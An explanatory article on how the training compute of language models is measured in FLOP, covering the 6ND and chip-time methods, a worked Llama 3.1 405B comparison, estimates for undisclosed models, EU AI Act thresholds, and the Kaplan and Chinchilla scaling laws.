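# Training compute in FLOP: how the scale of language models is measured and what increases it

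## What is training compute, and what raises it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating point operations (FLOP) and use the total to compare the scale of training across models. As of December 2026, the highest estimate charted by Our World in Data, which uses figures compiled by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. European Union law attaches duties to models whose training compute exceeds certain totals.

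Using more chips, faster chips, less idle time on each chip or a longer run increases training compute. Better training methods produce a better model from the same amount of compute.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are roughly word fragments. A short word may be one token and a long word several. To write a reply, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs again.

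The program contains a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training sets their values automatically, by repeated correction. The computer runs a stretch of text through the network, which is called the forward pass, and compares the probabilities the network gave for each next token with the token that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss. For a single token, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for a probability of 1. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, sometimes called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A backward pass through the network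 then calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it before repeating the process with the next stretch of text.

Developers repeat the forward and backward passes over trillions of tokens. Nearly all the work in both passes is multiplication and addition, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

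The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large and varied collection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. All later training is called post-training. Developers may continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Post-training also uses FLOP, though for most models so far pretraining has used more.

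Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculated totals for several unnamed small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and it took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

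By convention, a model's training compute includes the training of the final version but not the experiments that came before it. Counting those experiments can change how models compare. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole probably took more. Training compute also excludes inference, the computing used to answer users once the model is trained.

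### An amount and a speed

A computer stores a floating point number as some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One FLOP is one operation on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, measures its speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, multiplies this by 3,600 seconds to get a maximum of 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

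Many writers use "FLOPs" for an amount of computation and "FLOPS" for a speed, but others use the two interchangeably. For example, the law firm Pinsent Masons writes that a duty under the European rules begins when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ "FLOPS" to train a model, although the legal threshold is an amount. A speed of 10²⁵ FLOP/s would require about ten billion H100s, whereas the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of all kinds by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Writing FLOP for every amount, singular or plural, and FLOP/s for every speed removes the ambiguity.

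The word "compute" is also ambiguous. As Bengio and colleagues note, people use it for computing resources in general, for a rate of calculation and for the hardware. Older papers also use the petaflop-day, which is an amount of computation despite the speed in its name. It equals the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

A neural network's arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying an incoming number by a parameter and adding the product to a running sum. Chips usually do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which some software counts as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chip makers do so when they state the speed of their products. Either convention works, but anyone who counts the work one way and the chip's speed the other way will be wrong by a factor of two.

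### From 10²³ to 10²⁷

Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, so 10²⁷ is ten thousand times 10²³. A single H100 GPU running at its full rated speed would take a little over three years to perform 10²³ operations and about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁷.

European regulation starts at 10²³ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than this to train and can generate language, images or video from text may count as a general-purpose model. Developers reach this level with models of around a billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to 10²⁴. At 10²⁵, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which brings further duties. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models known to exceed that threshold,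 and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is at nearly four times that threshold. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, and GPT-6 Astra comes just short of 10²⁷. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares that last figure with repeating the whole training run of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times.

These figures are not equally reliable. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 for others to calculate its total, but OpenAI did not do so for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Estimation* classes GPT-4's figure as "speculative", meaning that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. About half of the models that Epoch AI considers notable have no figure, including many of the newest leading models. So although GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, it may not have had the largest training run.

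### Four factors that make up the total

However complicated the training, its compute must equal the speed of the machines multiplied by the time they ran. Written out, this gives an identity with four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

The rated speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is the share of that maximum used for the model's own arithmetic. The European Commission offers this formula to companies that need to know whether they have crossed a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, uses the same formula.

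Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, whose rated speeds add up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would take 27 days. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take 68 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a large run.

*Number of chips.* Money raises this term most directly. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Readers can use the identity to check whether such reports are consistent with each other. At the speed of an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about nine months to reach the estimated total for Astra. That is long for a training run. Either the chips were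 faster than H100s, there were many more than 100,000 of them, utilisation was unusually high, the run was very long, or the estimate is too high.

Chip designers raise the rated speed partly by building better circuits and partly by supporting less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the identity should use the rated speed for the number format the developer used. The Commission's guidelines and Epoch AI both count operations equally regardless of precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore record nearly twice the FLOP on the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less exact.

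*Utilisation.* Chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or other chips. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent. Engineers can raise it by improving software and networks to reduce the waiting.

A developer can increase training compute by training for longer. This costs more money because the chips can't be used for anything else during that time. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The length of runs is limited because a team that starts later can use better chips and methods. Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that runs will ever last more than a year.

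In a real cluster, the terms affect one another. Doubling the number of chips often yields somewhat less than double the compute, because more chips have more data to exchange and some of them do no arithmetic during the exchange. Even so, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

### Effective compute

The identity gives the number of operations and nothing about how well the developer used them. Two companies can each spend 10²⁵ FLOP and end up with models of very different ability, because one had a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data. Researchers handle this by converting the improvement into compute. Suppose that an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method reaches the same loss with 10²⁴. The new method has an efficiency gain of three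 (also known as its compute-equivalent gain). Anyone who now spends 10²⁵ FLOP on the new method can expect about the result that 3 × 10²⁵ would have bought with the old one. Epoch AI accordingly defines a second quantity:

**effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain**

Research raises the efficiency gain. Money also helps, but indirectly, by paying for researchers and their experiments.

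The first row shows a hypothetical run on 1,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 30 per cent utilisation for 10⁷ seconds (just under four months). The developer uses the reference method, so the efficiency gain is 1. Each later row doubles one of the five terms and keeps the others the same.

| Change | What the developer now has | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
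| None | The run as described | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Twice the chips | 2,000 chips | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Twice the rated speed | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Twice the utilisation | 60 per cent | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Twice the time | 2 × 10⁷ seconds | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Twice the efficiency | An efficiency gain of 2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Because the terms multiply, doubling all five at once would raise training compute sixteenfold, to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and effective compute thirty-twofold, to 9.6 × 10²⁵. Some doublings would be harder than others, because 60 per cent utilization is at the top of the range that developers achieve and a run of nearly eight months would be unusually long.

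Effective compute is also less precisely defined than the FLOP total. Chip logs can show how many operations took place, but the size of an efficiency gain depends on which older method it is compared with and how ability is measured. The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Epoch AI calls this oversimplified, since some improvements save a larger proportion in larger runs.

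In the last row of the example, the model improves as much as it would with twice the hardware, but the FLOP count stays at 3 × 10²⁴. A legal threshold in FLOP does not capture this kind of improvement. The EU AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as technology develops.

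## How is a model's training compute calculated?

There are two ways to calculate training compute. One counts the arithmetic operations that a model of a given size must do on a given amount of text. The other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published the figures required for both methods, so anyone can compare the results. For many other leading models, the developer has published neither set of figures, and outsiders have to work from indirect evidence.

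### Six operations per parameter per token

In a network layer with three inputs and two outputs, each output is the sum of the three inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter, so the layer has six parameters. For every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 12 FLOP in total, or two per parameter. The ratio is the same for a layer of any size, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

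The backward pass takes twice as many, because every layer needs two calculations of that size. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives them as follows. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the computer already has an error signal for each outgoing number, which is the amount the loss would change if that number changed slightly. To find out how to adjust a parameter, the computer multiplies this error signal by the incoming number that the parameter acted on and adds the product to a running sum over the tokens. This costs two FLOP per parameter. The layer below needs an error signal as well, and the computer gets it by multiplying the parameters by the error signals it has and adding up the results, for another two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token and the two passes together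 take 6N. Over D tokens this comes to:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to compare models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, N is 405 billion and D is 15.6 trillion, so each token takes 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP and the whole run takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same total. The match is so close that Meta probably used the formula too, in which case its figure is not an independent measurement.

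D is the number of tokens processed, so text that the developer uses four times counts four times. D also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Llama 3's tokenizer therefore produces about a fifth fewer tokens from the same English text, and training a model of the same size on that text takes about a fifth fewer FLOP.

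N should exclude the embedding table, where a language model looks up the parameters for each token, because a lookup involves no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out. In Llama 3.1 405B, the table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, a negligible half a per cent of the total, but in the 8-billion-parameter version it holds more than 6 per cent. Other omissions are even smaller. For example, the training program updates the parameters only once per batch, and a batch for the 405B model held 16 million tokens.

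### Attention and recomputation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network in which attention layers compare each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons multiply numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another. They use no parameters, so 6ND does not count them. The compute they require per token rises with the context length, the amount of text the model processes at once.

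As a rule of thumb, the ratio of the work spent comparing tokens with each other to the rest of the work is the context length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). In a model about 8,000 numbers wide, the comparisons would take as much work as everything else at a context of about 64,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could safely ignore the comparisons.

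Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384 numbers wide, and Meta did most of its pretraining with a context of 8,192 tokens. By the formulas in Nvidia's benchmarking guide for this model, the comparisons between tokens add about 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 8 per cent, to 6N. (Nvidia's total is 9 per cent above 6N, mainly because Nvidia enters 16 for one part of the attention layers where Meta's paper lists eight.) Even 8 per cent may be too high, since Nvidia counts the full context for every token, but each token is compared only with those before it, which on average make up half the context. Meta later lengthened the context to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the same formula gives 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token for the comparisons, more than for the rest of the model combined. A developer who did most of the training at such lengths would need a formula other than 6N.

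Recomputation also adds to the work the chips do. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates a total of 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and batches of four million tokens. Developers can save memory by discarding most of these results and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass increases the compute from 6N to about 8N FLOP per token.

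By convention, the repeated operations don't count towards training compute, because they save memory without changing the result of training. But Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that full recomputation made training 30 to 40 per cent slower. They then reorganised the work so that the chips had to recalculate only a small part of the results. This raised utilisation from 42.1 to 54.2 per cent on a model with 530 billion parameters and 2,240 Nvidia A100 chips, while 6ND stayed the same. A count of all the operations the chips perform, including the repeats, can be a third too high.

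### Mixture-of-experts and looped models

The derivation assumes that every token uses every parameter once. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. N in the formula must then be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each token. Epoch AI applies this rule in its database.

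A model's total parameter count can be much larger than the number of parameters it uses for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 with downloadable weights, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

- With active parameters: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
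- With all parameters: 6 × 1 trillion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The lower figure, which is well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, is correct. The higher figure is 31 times too large and would wrongly place the model well above that threshold. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on almost the same number of tokens, but it used about a thirteenth of the training compute.

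Looped models need the opposite correction because each token passes through some of the layers several times, which multiplies the arithmetic per parameter in those layers. The formula becomes 6 × D × (parameters outside the loop + passes × parameters inside it). If a model has 100 billion parameters and 40 billion of them are in layers that run three times, training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with 180 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. This assumes that the backward pass also goes through every repetition. If the developer skips some repetitions in the backward pass, those repetitions use only two FLOP per parameter per token instead of six.

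*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, describes OpenAI's model as "lightly looped" but doesn't give the number of passes. So even if Astra's parameter and token counts leaked, they would not be enough to calculate its training compute.

### Working from chip time

The hardware method avoids all these questions about the model's design. It is the identity from the previous section with the number of chips and the running time combined:

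**training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × rated FLOP/s × utilisation**

Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on Nvidia V100 chips, which have a rated speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. OpenAI did not give the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent. Multiplying the time in seconds by the rated speed and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

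The assumed utilisation rate is this method's weak point. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent, and prefers to count operations when it has enough information. The number format can cause a larger error, since mistaking 8-bit numbers for 16-bit ones changes the estimate by a factor of two. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, Epoch AI thinks the missing details about number format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

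### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to Meta's model card, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* and Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduce. Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training. At 40 per cent utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 per cent more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ from 6ND.

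Attention accounts for up to half of that gap. Including it raises the count from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This comparison is fair only if Meta included attention when it calculated utilisation, which it very probably did. Meta reports 38 per cent utilisation for the stage with a context of 131,072 tokens, where attention makes up more than half of the arithmetic by Nvidia's formula. If Meta had left attention out, the chips' true utilisation in that stage would have been close to 90 per cent, which is not believable.

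Lost time can explain the rest of the difference. When one of 16,384 chips fails, the whole job may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them unexpected, and says useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours on the model card include the lost time, the hardware-based estimate falls to between 4.0 and 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

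| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6ND plus attention at 8,192 tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time, if a tenth of it was lost | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

Recomputation is not part of the explanation, because Meta had enough memory to train on 8,192-token sequences without it. The GPU-hours in the model card may also cover the long-context stage and post-training, which would raise the hardware figure. Meta defines them as the total GPU time required for training each model, which leaves unclear whether those stages are included.

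The two methods agree within 20% before correction and within a few per cent after it, which is about as close as the inputs allow. Without Meta's utilisation figures, an outsider using Epoch AI's typical utilisation range would have estimated between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Estimates for undisclosed models

Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, but anyone estimating its training compute from that figure must guess the chips' speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. If 100,000 chips with the speed of an H100 ran for two months at 30 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were two and a half times as fast and ran for four months at 50 per cent, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁷. None of these guesses is extreme, yet the results differ more than eightfold. The published estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ is towards the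 top of this range.

Training compute can sometimes be estimated from the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, by dividing the known training cost by the rate that a cloud provider charged for its chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, from which it derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An estimate can also be based on another estimate. The start-up Inflection said that it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5. Applied to Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, this gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for an earlier and weaker model.

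When there are no usable facts about a model's training, Epoch AI has inferred its compute from test scores. It collects the scores of models with known training compute on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming) and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks.

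Epoch AI tested the procedure by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
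| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

The method works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If the model is more efficient, the method overestimates its training compute, which is probably what happened with DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and probably benefited from better training methods, or to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computing while they answer and so score higher than their training compute alone would predict. Leading models now commonly work this way, so the method is least useful for the models that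 people most want to know about. The average error of 2.2 was measured on models with published details, and the error may be larger for undisclosed ones.

A compute figure inferred from test scores cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because the reasoning would be circular. Epoch AI advises researchers to remove such figures before they study that relationship.

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they may be. Each grade stands for a 90 per cent confidence interval.

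| Grade | Possible error | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | Published figures, or only the utilisation missing |
| Likely | 10 times | Further details ambiguous, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | 31 times | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The grade reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a compute figure can be more certain than its grade suggests. The labels also differ between Epoch AI's pages. GPT-4's figure is graded speculative in the documentation but "low-precision" on the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where "low-precision" is one step better than "speculative".

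These margins are wide compared with many of the differences between models. If two models' estimates differ by a factor of two, the one with the lower estimate could easily have used more compute. In its mid-2025 search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI found 33, plus another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. A tenfold error matters less for long-run trends, because training compute has grown by many powers of ten.

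### Should failed runs and experiments count?

All of these methods estimate the compute used in the final training run. Developers also use compute on small trial runs, abandoned designs and large runs that fail. There is a reasonable case for including this compute, because a company starting from nothing would have to do much of the same work, so the final run understates what it takes to produce a model. Leaving it out can change how models rank, as Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 showed.

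How much compute is missing depends on which experiments one considers. The trials for a single design can use little compute. Before training the 405B model, Meta trained a series of small models on between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each and used the results to choose the size of the large one. A hundred runs at the top of that range would add less than 3 per cent to the final total. Similarly, a lecturer in a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare says that OpenAI tested designs for GPT-4 at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of full scale, though the lecturer did not know the actual cost.

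A company's total research compute is harder to attribute to a single model. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. That money paid for experiments and final training runs for many models. Nobody outside the company can say how much of it belongs to GPT-5, and OpenAI probably couldn't say exactly either, since one experiment may improve every later model.

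The main reason to keep experiments out of a model's total is that any division of shared research among several models would be arbitrary, and few companies would publish the records needed to check it. The final run has a clear beginning and end, and it is the only part of the work that sets the finished model's parameters, so its compute is the better measure for comparing models. Total research compute is more informative for comparing what companies spend or estimating what a newcomer would need, and it makes more sense to report it per company and per year than per model.

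Even for the final run, what to count is disputed. Chip-hours include work lost in a crash, but 6ND does not. If a developer builds on an existing model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to make the older one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. OpenAI says other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and their work also used compute.

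## Why did compute become the measure of scale?

A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, training tokens or compute. Developers can fit a scaling law to many small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. Scaling laws also show how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training tokens. If developers divide it well, they can predict the loss from the FLOP total alone.

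### The first scaling laws

The curves that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 were power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling a model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95, as long as the model had plenty of text and training time. Ten times the compute, divided in the best way, multiplied the loss by about 0.89, and this trend held over eight powers of ten. The shape of the network hardly mattered, as varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

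"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It found that the best number of parameters grew as C⁰·⁷³, where C is training compute, and the best number of tokens as C⁰·²⁷. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. As long as most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, ranking them by parameter count gave nearly the same order as ranking them by compute, so parameter count was an adequate measure of scale.

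Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The compute law predicted a lower loss there than the data law allowed for so little training text, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. One of their methods was to fit this formula to the final losses:

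**L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

- L is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain of the next word.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss that comes from a limited amount of training text, with B and β in the same roles.

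The five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses, and they change with the text, the tokenizer and the network design. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted them to data read off one of the original graphs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

With these values, Gopher's loss comes to 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 2.00. The shortage of text adds more than twice as much to the loss as the shortage of parameters, so Gopher was too large for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, which comes to 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding.

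Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a standard collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 subjects. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test texts, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam questions and similar tasks. They could compare only these two runs at large scale.

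### How to divide a compute budget

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with C FLOP who chooses N parameters can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

**L = E + A/Nᵅ + B(6N/C)ᵝ**

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

**αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ**

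At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

**N = G(C/6)ᵃ and D = (1/G)(C/6)ᵇ**

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB) raised to the power 1/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly equal, a and b are both close to one half (0.51 and 0.49 in the refit). A hundred times the compute should therefore go into about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. The fits put this ratio at about 20.

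With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For 10²⁶ FLOP:

- N = √(10²⁶/120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹, or about 0.9 trillion parameters
- D = 20N ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³, or about 18 trillion tokens

The refitted constants give 1.0 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss is the same to three decimal places.

Both answers extrapolate a long way, since Chinchilla took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula and a version in which the N and D terms interact to the same sets of smaller runs. At the compute of today's largest models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters from the two fits differed by a factor of 100. The best ratio also depends on the training text. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B from its own small runs and trained it on about 39 tokens per parameter.

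### Why the two studies disagreed

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues copied the main features of Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The best model size grew as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent after each change.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
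|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Final layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Decay removed, optimiser and batch size tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

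The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left out this layer's compute, probably because the layer shared its parameters with the embedding table. In the smallest models, it accounts for most of the arithmetic. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it does.

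Warm-up is the start of training, when the program gradually raises the learning rate, the size of its adjustments to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used 1.57 billion tokens of warm-up for every model, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to complete it. This inflated the best number of training tokens at low compute, which made that number seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

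Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed learning-rate decay, which lowers the learning rate later in training. In Porian's runs, the decay changed the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also found that decay was not the main cause of the gap, and attributed most of it to Kaplan's small models and omission of embedding parameters. When they applied the Chinchilla formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and left out embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Parameter counting explains more of the gap in their analysis than in Porian's, perhaps because their simulated models started at 790 parameters and Porian's smallest had five million.

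The Chinchilla paper also had an error. Its printed constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early, and their refit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but the ratio stayed near 20 under all three readings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curves fit the original data better than the Chinchilla formula but lead to similar exponents.

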